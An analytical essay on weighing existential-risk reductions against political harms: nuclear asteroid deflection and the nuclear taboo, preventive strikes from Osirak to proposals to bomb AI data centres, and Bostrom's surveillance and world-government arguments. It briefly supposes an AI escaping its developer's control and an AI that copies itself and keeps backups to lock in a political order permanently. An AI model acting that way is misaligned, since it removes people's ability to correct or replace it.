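An exercise in 2019 showed how indecision could leave a city undefended. An imaginary asteroid between 140 and 220 metres wide was due to hit Denver in eight years. In the scenario, space agencies from the United States, Europe, Russia, China and Japan built six spacecraft to ram it, and three reached it. They pushed most of it off course, but a 60-metre fragment broke away and headed for New York. The participants had argued about sending a nuclear device as a backup but hadn't agreed in time to save the city.

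Critics of using nuclear explosives against asteroids often have smaller dangers in mind. *Nuclear Nonsolution* (Marcialis, Barlow and Lebofsky, 2018) rejects the option using the example of an asteroid 10 to 50 metres wide, which is no threat to humanity. Scientific American objected that a nuclear push is imprecise and could put the asteroid on a path that brings it back a few years later. Byers and Boley think nearly the opposite, because a spacecraft carrying a nuclear device can study the asteroid first and then choose where to explode, whereas a colliding spacecraft has to hit from whatever direction its orbit allows. Nobody has tried a nuclear explosion on an asteroid, so neither side can be sure.

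Supporting the use of nuclear explosives against asteroids doesn't require keeping warheads in orbit. Koplow would rely on the Security Council to authorise a particular mission, with limits on the number of devices and the states involved. Green suggests a narrow legal exception, with an international body making the decision. Either approach would keep much of the benefit given years of warning, and would do less harm to the norm because states would be following an agreed rule rather than breaking one. Neither would help much if the warning were too short to build anything.

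### The break-even rise in war risk

Let a be the annual risk that the option removes, w the annual chance of nuclear war, and s the harm from the asteroid divided by the harm from a nuclear war. The option's benefit disappears if it raises the chance of war by the fraction

(a / w) × s.

Suppose that the option removes the whole remaining risk of 1 in 10 million a year, and that the chance of nuclear war is 0.38% a year. If the two disasters are equally bad, the break-even is

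0.0000001 / 0.0038 = 0.000026,

or about 0.003%. A programme that raised the chance of war from 0.38% to 0.38001% would do as much harm as good.

The two disasters may not be equally bad. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* cites a study in which a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, but many nuclear wars would be smaller. The toll from a large asteroid is uncertain too. Baum's *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* (2018) found that researchers have concentrated on physical effects and left out some effects on people.

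| Harm from the asteroid | Harm from a nuclear war | Rise in war risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion deaths | 5 billion deaths | 0.0005% |
| Equal to the war | Equal to the asteroid | 0.003% |
| Everyone dies | 5 billion deaths | 0.004% |
| Everyone dies | 100 million deaths | 0.2% |
| Extinction, counting only lost future generations | 1 in 100 chance of extinction | 0.3% |
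| Extinction, counting only lost future generations | 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction | 3% |

The break-even is over five thousand times as high in the last row as in the first. Most of the difference comes from whether we care about deaths or extinction. A nuclear war could kill billions and still leave enough survivors to rebuild, so someone who cares almost entirely about future generations can accept a much larger increase in the risk of war.

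The lower rows probably make the nuclear option look better than it is, because an asteroid one kilometre wide would be unlikely to kill everyone. The one that wiped out the dinosaurs was at least ten kilometres wide, and Scientific American reported that astronomers had already found all the near-Earth asteroids of that size. If the option also worked in only one case out of ten, every figure in the last column would be ten times lower.

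### When damage to a norm can only be bounded

Nobody could measure a 0.003% change in the chance of nuclear war, because published estimates of the chance itself differ by a factor of ten. *Mathematical optimization* gives an earlier range of 0.3% to 3% a year and suggests it may now be too low. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* gets roughly 0.1% to 1% from a model based on past close calls, and adds that the years since the Cold War put only weak limits on the current risk. The gap between 0.3% and 3% is 270,000 times as large as the change that would cancel the option's benefit.

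Because the break-even change in the chance of war is only 0.003%, the decision depends mainly on how the programme affects relations between nuclear powers. Such a small break-even doesn't make the option a bad idea. A summit or a trade dispute could easily change the chance of war by more than that, and governments can't avoid everything that might. A joint asteroid programme could also lower the risk by giving rival states practice in working together. We need other evidence to tell whether the programme's effect on relations is good or bad.

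We can estimate the damage to a norm when people have broken it often and someone has recorded what followed. For example, many governments have failed to repay their debts, so economists can study how much more those governments later paid to borrow. No such record exists for the nuclear taboo, because no state has broken it since it formed. India's 1974 test is one of the few related cases, but it concerned a different norm.

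Even where we can't estimate the damage, we may be able to say how large it could be. The effect on disarmament today is small at most, since twenty extra devices add little to the thousands that already exist. For the taboo, we can calculate a threshold: the chance of destroying it above which the programme does more harm than good. Suppose nuclear war would be twice as likely without the taboo. If the asteroid and the war are equally bad, the threshold is 1 in 38,000, and nobody can show that the actual chance is lower. If only extinction matters, and one nuclear war in a thousand would cause it, the threshold is 1 in 38. It is fairly easy to believe that a small programme under international control would stay below that.

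An upper limit like this settles the decision only when it falls on one side of the break-even point. Otherwise, it is usually best to change the plan so that it damages the norm less, as Koplow and Green propose.

### The broken treaty in the example measure

The same reasoning applies to the broken treaty in the example measure, which has an expected net gain of 7,200 lives among people now alive. At 0.38% a year, the chance of a nuclear war during the decade is about 3.7%. If such a war would kill 5 billion people, the broken treaty cancels this gain by making war more likely by

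7,200 / (5 billion × 0.037) ≈ 0.00004,

or 0.004%. If the damage to the treaty lasts fifty years instead of ten, the limit is less than 0.001%.

For someone who cares only about extinction, the limit is nearly 3% over the decade if one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity. So the person-affecting view makes the measure much less valuable, and it also means that a much smaller increase in the risk of war would cancel the benefit. Breaking the treaty is easier to justify on Bostrom's view, at least as far as the risk of war is concerned.

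The danger also depends on which treaty the government breaks. A quarrel over an agreement on labelling laboratory samples could hardly account for one part in 25,000 of the risk of nuclear war, so the government can reasonably ignore that danger. But nobody can rule out an effect of that size from breaking an arms control treaty between nuclear powers, or the ban on attacking other states. In that case, a government that counts only people now alive can't show that the measure does any good, even leaving aside the $50 billion cost. It would do better to ask the other parties for an exception, or to withdraw with the notice the treaty requires, before it spends anything on the measure.

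## Preventive strikes on dangerous technology

The UN Charter forbids states from attacking one another. A government that bombed a foreign laboratory or computing centre to lower the risk of extinction would break that rule and probably kill people. The danger might never have arisen anyway.

### Pre-emption, prevention and the Charter

Pre-emption means using force against an attack that is about to happen, such as by destroying enemy bombers while their crews are boarding. Prevention means using force against a danger that may grow, such as by destroying a factory because the enemy might build bombers there in ten years. The difference matters because a state that holds off on a pre-emptive strike will be attacked anyway, but one that holds off on a preventive strike may never have to fight.

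Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force. There are two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, Article 51 doesn't let a state strike first, but many lawyers accept a narrow right to pre-empt. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that this was lawful only if the need was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

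A panel advising the UN Secretary-General restated the tests for striking first in 2004. A state may act if the attack is imminent, if nothing short of force would stop it (necessity), and if the force is no greater than the threat requires (proportionality). If the danger is more distant, the state has to persuade the Security Council to authorize force. The panel refused states a right to take preventive action on their own because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

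A strike on a dangerous research project would rarely pass these tests. The danger usually isn't imminent, and a laboratory leak or an AI that escapes its developer's control isn't an armed attack. A state that broke a treaty to deflect an asteroid might plead necessity, but that plea doesn't excuse aggression. The only remaining legal route is authorization by the Security Council, where China, Russia, Britain, France and the United States could each veto a strike on their own projects.

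Requiring a threat to be imminent, as Walzer does for a supreme emergency, could delay action until it is too late. But it also protects against mistakes, because an army massing at a border is much easier to verify than another state's future intentions.

### The one percent doctrine and Iraq

In late 2001, American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. The journalist Ron Suskind reports in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if they certainly were.

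Treating a 1% chance as a certainty multiplies the estimated benefit of acting by a hundred and leaves the estimated harm unchanged. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hostile state will kill a million people with a nuclear bomb unless someone invades it. Invading saves 10,000 lives in expectation. An official who follows this rule will count a million lives saved, and will think the invasion worthwhile even if it kills 200,000 people. He also can't apply the rule consistently, because an invasion usually has at least a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe itself, and he would have to treat that as certain too.

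The American national security strategy of 2002 stretched the word "pre-emption" to cover threats whose time and place were unknown. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Their formal legal case relied on earlier Security Council resolutions, but President Bush defended the war to the public largely as a way to stop Iraq from using or sharing weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles reports of deaths, has recorded about 200,000 civilians killed by violence since the invasion. The Congressional Research Service put American spending on the war at about $815 billion by 2014.

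Saddam Hussein probably hoped to resume his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, so the invasion may have removed some later danger. But sanctions and inspections had kept those programmes shut with far less harm than the war caused.

American intelligence agencies said with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, so the Iraq war is not a clear example of acting on a small probability. It is a better example of how governments can be badly wrong about another country's secret technology even when they feel sure. Preventive strikes nearly always depend on judgements of this kind.

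### Whether the strike on Osirak slowed Iraq down

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which France had sold to Iraq. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel said it had acted in self-defence before the reactor could produce material for a bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

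Many people still regard Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a model of successful prevention. It killed few people and didn't start a wider war, and Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought the United States and its allies ten years later. Dick Cheney, then US Secretary of Defense, thanked the former head of the Israeli air force for making that war easier.

The political scientist Dan Reiter disputes this account. He argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material, that French technicians and international inspectors would have made cheating difficult, and that the attack may have strengthened Saddam's determination to get a weapon. *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds mixed effects. Before the attack, Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no dedicated weapons programme; afterwards it started one in secret. The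 attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, it was close to being able to build a weapon.

On her account, the strike delayed one route to a bomb but led to a programme that was much harder to monitor. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended that programme. So if Osirak counts as a success, part of the credit belongs to a war that Iraq provoked by invading Kuwait.

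In a more recent case, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and officials disagreed about whether the strikes had set the programme back by months or years. Eight months later, the two countries attacked Iran again.

American officials considered attacking China's nuclear weapons programme in 1963 and 1964, when many of them feared what Mao would do with a bomb. President Johnson's advisers recommended against an unprovoked attack, and the government decided not to strike. China tested its first weapon in October 1964 and has never used one in war. The officials who feared the worst were wrong, though this doesn't prove that waiting was safe.

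### Proposals to use force against AI projects

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs in a March 2023 essay for *Time*. He wanted governments to track the specialised chips used for them and to make no exceptions for their own armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war less than a violation of the ban. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. He later stressed that he was calling for states to enforce an agreement and that he opposed violence by individuals.

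Yudkowsky thinks that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so his argument doesn't depend on accepting deaths for a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. If the chance of extinction is 95%, stopping such AI for good would save an expected 7.8 billion people now alive, more than the 5 billion whom a large nuclear war might kill. His conclusion is reasonable given that probability, so his critics do better to dispute the probability or question whether an airstrike would stop AI for good. Legally, a treaty doesn't bind countries that never joined it, so the Security Council would still have to authorise a strike on one of them.

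In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter rivals. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they argue that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to develop superintelligence alone, and will therefore use force to stop that rival. Sabotage could start with covert interference and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. The three think MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' position. They want governments to make it more stable, partly by being clear about how each side would escalate.

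If the threat worked, nobody would have to carry it out. But MAIM requires a state to act before its rival succeeds, on uncertain evidence about how close the rival is, whereas a nuclear power can wait until an enemy attacks and then retaliate. A state that waits too long may lose the ability to act at all, so both sides have a reason to strike early. Threatening force is also illegal under Article 2(4) if using it would be.

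A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online post about the paper, praised its candour about physical attacks but complained that it presents what its authors want as inevitable. The complaint seems fair, because predicting that great powers will sabotage each other can make each more likely to prepare for it.

The most recent proposal has received the most misleading coverage. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report published by the think tank CNAS on 27 August 2026, considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as people on a wide range of tasks, could affect the rivalry between the United States and China. One of its nine recommendations is that American policymakers hold a "scenario exercise" to examine how, and in what circumstances, the United States might prevent China from developing AGI. The others include creating diplomatic channels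 with China and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

In a report for the think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes wants officials to examine military strikes on Chinese AI data centres as an option. In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he calls physical attacks the "most dangerous" option and the one most likely to escalate. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, emphasised the possibility of bombing the data centres. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes strikes as the think tank's recommendation, but CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy (CNAS, 2025), so the proposal is Stokes's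 own.

Exercises are a sensible way to find out whether an option is as bad as it looks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises run by the research organisation RAND, in which participants respond to an imaginary AGI crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor. But even discussing strikes publicly has a downside. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treats the report as close to official thinking in Washington and calls talk of such attacks "indistinguishable from terrorism". The newspaper has obvious reasons to exaggerate, but Chinese officials who believe the editorial will have more reason to hide their AI projects.

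### How much time a strike would buy

One quantitative model estimates that attacks on computing capacity would delay a rival's progress towards superintelligence by roughly one to five years. The model starts with a forecast of each country's computing power and of how quickly better algorithms reduce the amount needed. It then removes some of the rival's computing power and calculates how much later the rival reaches a fixed level of capability. It assumes that the rival keeps racing and pays to rebuild, and that the attacks destroy only computing capacity and the means of producing it.

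A single attack on existing data centres causes little delay, even if it destroys 90% of a country's computing power, because new capacity soon replaces it. Stopping the supply of new chips causes a longer delay, and attacking new capacity as it appears causes an even longer one. None of the modelled attacks delays superintelligence by more than three years if launched in the last year before it would have arrived. A government can also take over the surviving computers and give nearly all of them to its leading developer. In some cases, that developer ends up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

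According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, having ten times as much computing power is worth a lead of about one to two years. By this rough rule, destroying 90% of a country's computing capacity, a tenfold cut, should set it back by about one to two years, which is similar to the figure above. The setback should shrink as the country rebuilds.

These estimates depend on guesses about algorithms that nobody has yet invented. If superintelligence needs far more computing power than the model assumes, destroying chips would cause a longer delay. An attack might also frighten off private investors, an effect the model leaves out. But Osirak makes it easy to believe the general finding that a strike delays a project without ending it.

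Preventive strikes conflict with the legal test of imminence. An attack gains the most time early in a project, but that is also when there is the least evidence that the project is dangerous. By the time the danger is imminent, the rival already has most of what it needs to finish.

### The time gained against the risk of war

Time doesn't make anyone safer unless somebody uses it well. Suppose a rival's AI project has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and each year of extra safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A one-year delay lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, and a five-year delay by

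10% × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 4.1 percentage points.

Against this we have to set the chance, q, that the strike leads to a nuclear war. If such a war would kill 5 billion of the 8.2 billion people now alive, the strike saves lives in expectation only if

q < fall in extinction risk × 8.2 / 5.

Someone who cares only about future generations would replace 8.2 / 5 with 100 if one nuclear war in a hundred would end humanity.

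| Extinction risk from the project | Delay | Fall in risk, percentage points | Highest acceptable chance of war, counting people now alive | Highest acceptable chance of war, counting only future generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 1.0 | 1.6% | 100% |
| 10% | 5 years | 4.1 | 6.7% | no limit |
| 1% | 1 year | 0.10 | 0.16% | 10% |
| 1% | 5 years | 0.41 | 0.67% | 41% |

If the strike, like the example measure, has a net gain of 7,200 lives among people now alive, the highest acceptable chance of war is about 1 in 700,000.

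Nobody knows how likely a nuclear war would be after an attack on Chinese or American territory. India and Pakistan bombed each other in 2025 without using nuclear weapons, so such a war isn't inevitable. But ruling out a 1.6% chance with reasonable confidence would take about 180 similar attacks without a nuclear war, and only a few have occurred. People who count only those now alive therefore can't show that a strike on a nuclear power's AI project would be worthwhile, even if the project carries a 10% risk of extinction.

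The table, which seems to justify almost any strike for people who care about future generations, assumes that the attack changes nothing else about AI development. But a country that has just been bombed is likely to move its research into secret military sites and to hurry. If the system it eventually builds is 11% more likely to cause extinction than it would have been after a peaceful delay of the same length, the benefit of a one-year delay is gone. An increase of 69% cancels the benefit of a five-year delay. The paper on the delay model raises a similar concern, because time gained by force may be less useful for safety research, which benefits from openness and cooperation.

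A strike reduces the risk of extinction only if the striking country also slows down its own work. If the United States bombed China's data centres and then kept developing AI at full speed, the world would face the risk from the American system at about the same time as before. Preventing a rival from gaining power might still serve American interests, but it wouldn't by itself make extinction less likely. The example of a tenth less risk each year therefore overstates the benefit of a strike by a government that mainly wants to win.

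A person-affecting calculation should also include the deaths caused by delay, which Bostrom stresses. About 62 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would have saved them all and the existential risk is 10%, a one-year delay saves an expected 82 million lives by lowering that risk and loses about 56 million by postponing cures. The highest acceptable chance of war then falls from 1.6% to about 0.5%.

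The case for a strike also weakens if states can tolerate a rival's AGI. Rodriguez, summarising an interview with two researchers, reports their view that even a state with a massive lead couldn't fully impose its will on an adversary that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. AI might help the leading state find those weapons, but the state could hardly be certain of destroying them all in a first attempt. This argument doesn't apply to an AI that nobody controls. But it suggests that fear of domination is a poor reason to risk nuclear war, since the weapons that make a strike so dangerous also offer protection against domination.

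In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend preparing for advanced AI whatever course it takes, by making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's military uses of AI. Diplomacy is another option, and CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up further talks. Both options leave some risk, but a strike can't meet the legal test of necessity until they have been tried.

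### The data centres attacked in March 2026

Governments have already bombed data centres, though for other reasons. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike damaged a third, in Bahrain. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

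The law of armed conflict applies to such attacks whether or not the attacker had a right to go to war. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Storing intelligence or running military AI would meet the first condition, but a business contract with an army wouldn't be enough. When in doubt, the attacker must presume the building is civilian. Iranian state television said the attacks were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy, but an attacker must establish that role before it attacks.

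Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat the whole of such a building as a military target and don't count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an attacker must count that damage, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. On either view, the attacker must count deaths among staff and neighbours and foreseeable deaths elsewhere, such as in hospitals that depend on the servers, but generally not people's loss of access to their bank accounts.

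Moffet and Travers say the Iranian attacks were probably war crimes. Just Security is more cautious because nobody has published enough about how the centres were used. The attacks were unlawful unless armed forces were using the centres or almost certainly would in future.

These rules would give much more protection to a data centre that trains a commercial AI model than to one that runs an army's targeting software. An attacker can't rely on the mere possibility that the commercial model will become a weapon. But this protection is weakening as armed forces buy more of their computing from private companies. Fortune (2026), reporting on an essay by the retired American general David Deptula, quotes him describing data as a "strategic asset". A state that accepts this description will find it easier to present an enemy's data centres as military targets.

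The norm against bombing data centres is therefore much weaker than the one against using nuclear weapons, and both sides in a single war appear to have broken it within a week. One more attack might do less harm to it, but a peacetime strike to stop a technology would set a broader precedent, under which a state could bomb civilian industry abroad because of what it might one day produce. The United States would have a lot to lose if other countries followed that example, since it has about 45% of the world's data centres.

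## Whether political losses are permanent: surveillance and world government

Attacks on data centres might weaken the rules against war for a few years or for centuries. Lost liberty may also return quickly or never. For someone who cares mainly about the long-run future, the duration of a political loss can matter far more than its severity.

Suppose the example measure also needed restrictions that made everyone's life 5% worse. If humanity can expect Bostrom's secure billion years, reducing extinction risk by one in a million is worth a thousand of those years. The restrictions would have to last 20,000 years to cancel that gain.

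| How long the 5% loss lasts | Share of a billion-year future lost | Loss compared with the measure's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 in 2 billion | 1/2,000 |
| 100 years | 1 in 200 million | 1/200 |
| 20,000 years | 1 in a million | equal |
| 1 million years | 1 in 20,000 | 50 times as large |
| Permanently | 1 in 20 | 50,000 times as large |

Even a 1-in-50,000 chance that the restrictions become permanent would therefore cancel the gain.

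If only people now alive count, the limit falls to about seven hours. With 40 years left on average, each person gains about 21 minutes of life in expectation from the measure, and a 5% loss cancels that gain in seven hours. If future people count too, but humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, as in Thorstad's bleakest case, the limit is about four days. Only people who expect a very long future can easily accept a temporary loss of this size for so small a reduction in risk, and a permanent loss would also be worst on their view.

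### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument for accepting such restrictions. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

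Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No government could have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the materials, and eventually someone would have destroyed a city.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" proposes that if technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves. And people have very varied motives, with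 a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly as a result.

Bostrom argues that gentler remedies would not be enough. The threat of punishment doesn't deter people who don't mind being caught. Halving the number of such people might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, since nobody knows whether it would take thousands of them to devastate civilisation or just one. He concludes that general protection would require extremely effective policing within states and much stronger governance between them. Preventing some disasters would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone.

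He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Losing 15% of the population would now mean 1.2 billion deaths, but humanity could recover, so it need not be an existential catastrophe. Permanent surveillance that prevented such a disaster might be worth accepting for the sake of people now alive, yet still be terrible for the long-run future.

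### What universal monitoring would involve

In Bostrom's illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send police. Bostrom deliberately gave the device the Orwellian name "freedom tag" to remind readers how governments might use it.

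Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. With today's population, this would cost about $1.15 trillion a year, still close to 1%. Over a decade, that is 230 times the price of the example measure, so to match its price per unit of risk, the system would need to lower extinction risk by 0.023 percentage points. That is only about an eightieth of the decade's risk on Ord's figure. Bostrom thinks the system might even pay for itself by reducing crime. But his estimate covers only money, and the objections to the system are mostly about liberty.

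He lists several of them himself. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could force its views on everyone else. People who thought everything they said was being recorded might become bland and cautious. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If a bad ideology or special interest captured it, the government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better alternative.

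Bostrom doubts that states could wait until someone discovers a black ball before building a reliable monitoring system, because building it would take years and they might have only days or hours of warning. They could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is also risky. He suggests designing it to work only if several independent bodies agree. Starting a careful project in calm times might also prevent a more dangerous one from being rushed through in a panic.

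### A conditional argument or a proposal

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) calls extreme policing and surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution" and says his paper makes clear policy recommendations. It cites a box headed "Policy Implications", which says that a general ability to deal with certain black balls would require real-time worldwide surveillance. Another critical essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, refers throughout to "Bostrom's plan", though it grants that he doesn't claim the plan would be desirable overall.

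The paper doesn't support the phrase "preferred solution". Bostrom says he offers "no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". He claims only that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, which other reasons may outweigh. He adds that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is. The same box recommends narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories. The essay also exaggerates Bostrom's illustration. It describes armed police imprisoning or killing people at any sign of dangerous research, whereas in Bostrom's version an arrest may follow if someone ignores repeated warnings.

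But his critics have reason to worry about how people will use the argument. He makes the case for these powers at length and says almost nothing about their downsides until near the end because, he says, they are already well known. He also advises anyone who can influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only general protection. An official who wanted more power could quote that advice and leave out the qualifications.

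### A world government that makes the future 5% worse

A world government could succeed in reducing the risk of extinction and still do more harm than good. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of one that removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future permanently 5% worse. MacAskill and Assadi call the gain from the lower risk "existential impact" and the loss of value in the surviving future "trajectory impact".

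The general rule follows from comparing the future with and without the measure. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe without it, Δp the amount by which the measure raises that chance, and d the share of the future's value that it permanently destroys. The measure improves the future in expectation only if

(P + Δp)(1 − d) > P, or d < Δp / (P + Δp).

For the world government, the limit is 0.01 / 1, or 1%. When the baseline risk is small, P is close to 1, so the limit is roughly Δp, which for the example measure is one part in a million.

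The 1% and the 5% are invented figures, and the answer changes with them. If the world government removed all of the 1-in-30 risk that Ord estimates from engineered pandemics, a 5% loss would still be too much. If it removed the whole 1-in-6 risk he estimates, a loss of up to about 17% would be acceptable. The answer also depends on whether the loss is permanent. If the 5% loss had only a 20% chance of lasting, and would otherwise be negligible, the original world government would break even.

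Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, gives no weight to this 5% loss. But suppose the world government instead had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent dictatorship under which the future was worth nothing. Such a dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe, so the chance of avoiding one would fall from 99% to 95%, and under maxipok the government should be rejected. The dispute is therefore about permanent losses too mild to count as existential catastrophes.

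### Whether the future is all or nothing

Bostrom's defence is that such middling losses may hardly ever occur. He has written that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and that many good-enough civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course. If so, a somewhat authoritarian world government would either correct itself in time or ruin the future.

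MacAskill and Assadi reply with the case of an immortal dictator. He might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. He might even avoid moral arguments because he didn't want them to change his mind. A more hopeful argument is that very rich people eventually have all they want for themselves, so even a weak wish to do good would direct most of their remaining wealth. But some people's selfish wishes have no limit, and others are mistaken about what is good and might spend the resources of whole galaxies on temples to their god.

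Futures could also fall into two groups if value has a fairly low upper limit, since most surviving civilisations would come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi object that a limit on how good things can get doesn't imply a limit on how bad they can get. If suffering can keep increasing across some 10²² star systems while happiness soon reaches its limit, even a tiny chance of the worst futures could make human survival bad in expectation, which would make this view a very strange basis for a rule about preventing extinction.

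The remaining argument is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary good uses, so any future without it would be close to worthless by comparison. The evidence is thin, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical intensity of light and sound, and there are signs that pleasure behaves similarly.

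Their best reply works even if that argument is right. Groups may divide up the world's resources, or the stars, and use them differently. If groups that use resources extremely well control 50% of them rather than 49%, the future is about 2% better, even if the chance of catastrophe stays the same. A world government could easily affect that share by suppressing some cultures and favouring others.

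They also argue that uncertainty favours a wide range of outcomes, because averaging an all-or-nothing view with other views gives some weight to intermediate outcomes. This argument is less convincing, because the all-or-nothing view can dominate the average if far more is at stake when it is true. They answer that giving it so much weight leads to fanaticism, since a still more extreme view would then dominate it.

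### How a temporary arrangement could become permanent

Empires and ideologies have always ended eventually, so someone might accept that mild losses are possible but think that perhaps only extinction has effects that persist for millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi think technology could make such losses last through lock-in, when a civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

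Advanced AI could make political losses permanent. Human rulers die, and their successors change policy. An AI system that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and compare its current goals with those of an earlier version. Settling space could also make losses permanent. If the distances between stars make each star system much easier to defend than to attack, the first groups to claim them might hold them indefinitely and preserve the values and institutions they brought.

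Politics before advanced AI would still matter. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who takes power for ten years and uses that time to secure another twenty. If advanced AI arrives within those twenty years, he may be able to make his rule permanent. Emergency surveillance could similarly help a government hold power until advanced AI arrives.

They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, though this is a judgement about technology nobody has built yet. But the long-run argument needs only a small chance of lock-in. Suppose that chance is 1% this century, the same as the superforecasters' figure for extinction. Restrictions that made life 5% worse would then cancel the example measure's gain if they became part of the locked-in order in one out of every 500 cases of lock-in.

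That calculation should include only the extra chance of lock-in that the measure creates. Bostrom notes that societies may gradually adopt near-total surveillance anyway, because it is cheap and convenient. If so, a system with good safeguards might take the place of a worse one, and its trajectory impact could even be positive.

### Response risk

Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that efforts to prevent a catastrophe will do more harm than good. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change includes responses when it assesses risk, along with hazards and people's exposure and vulnerability to them. Cremer and Kemp think studies of existential risk usually concentrate on hazards and neglect the other three.

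They worry most about what they call the Stomp Reflex, in which a government uses an emergency to strengthen and conceal its own authority. Fear makes extreme powers easier to justify, so a threat to all of humanity gives governments the best excuse. They also argue that the armed forces, technology companies and powerful states that create many of the dangers often control the surveillance too. They would rather ban or delay dangerous technologies and have assemblies of ordinary citizens judge any drastic response.

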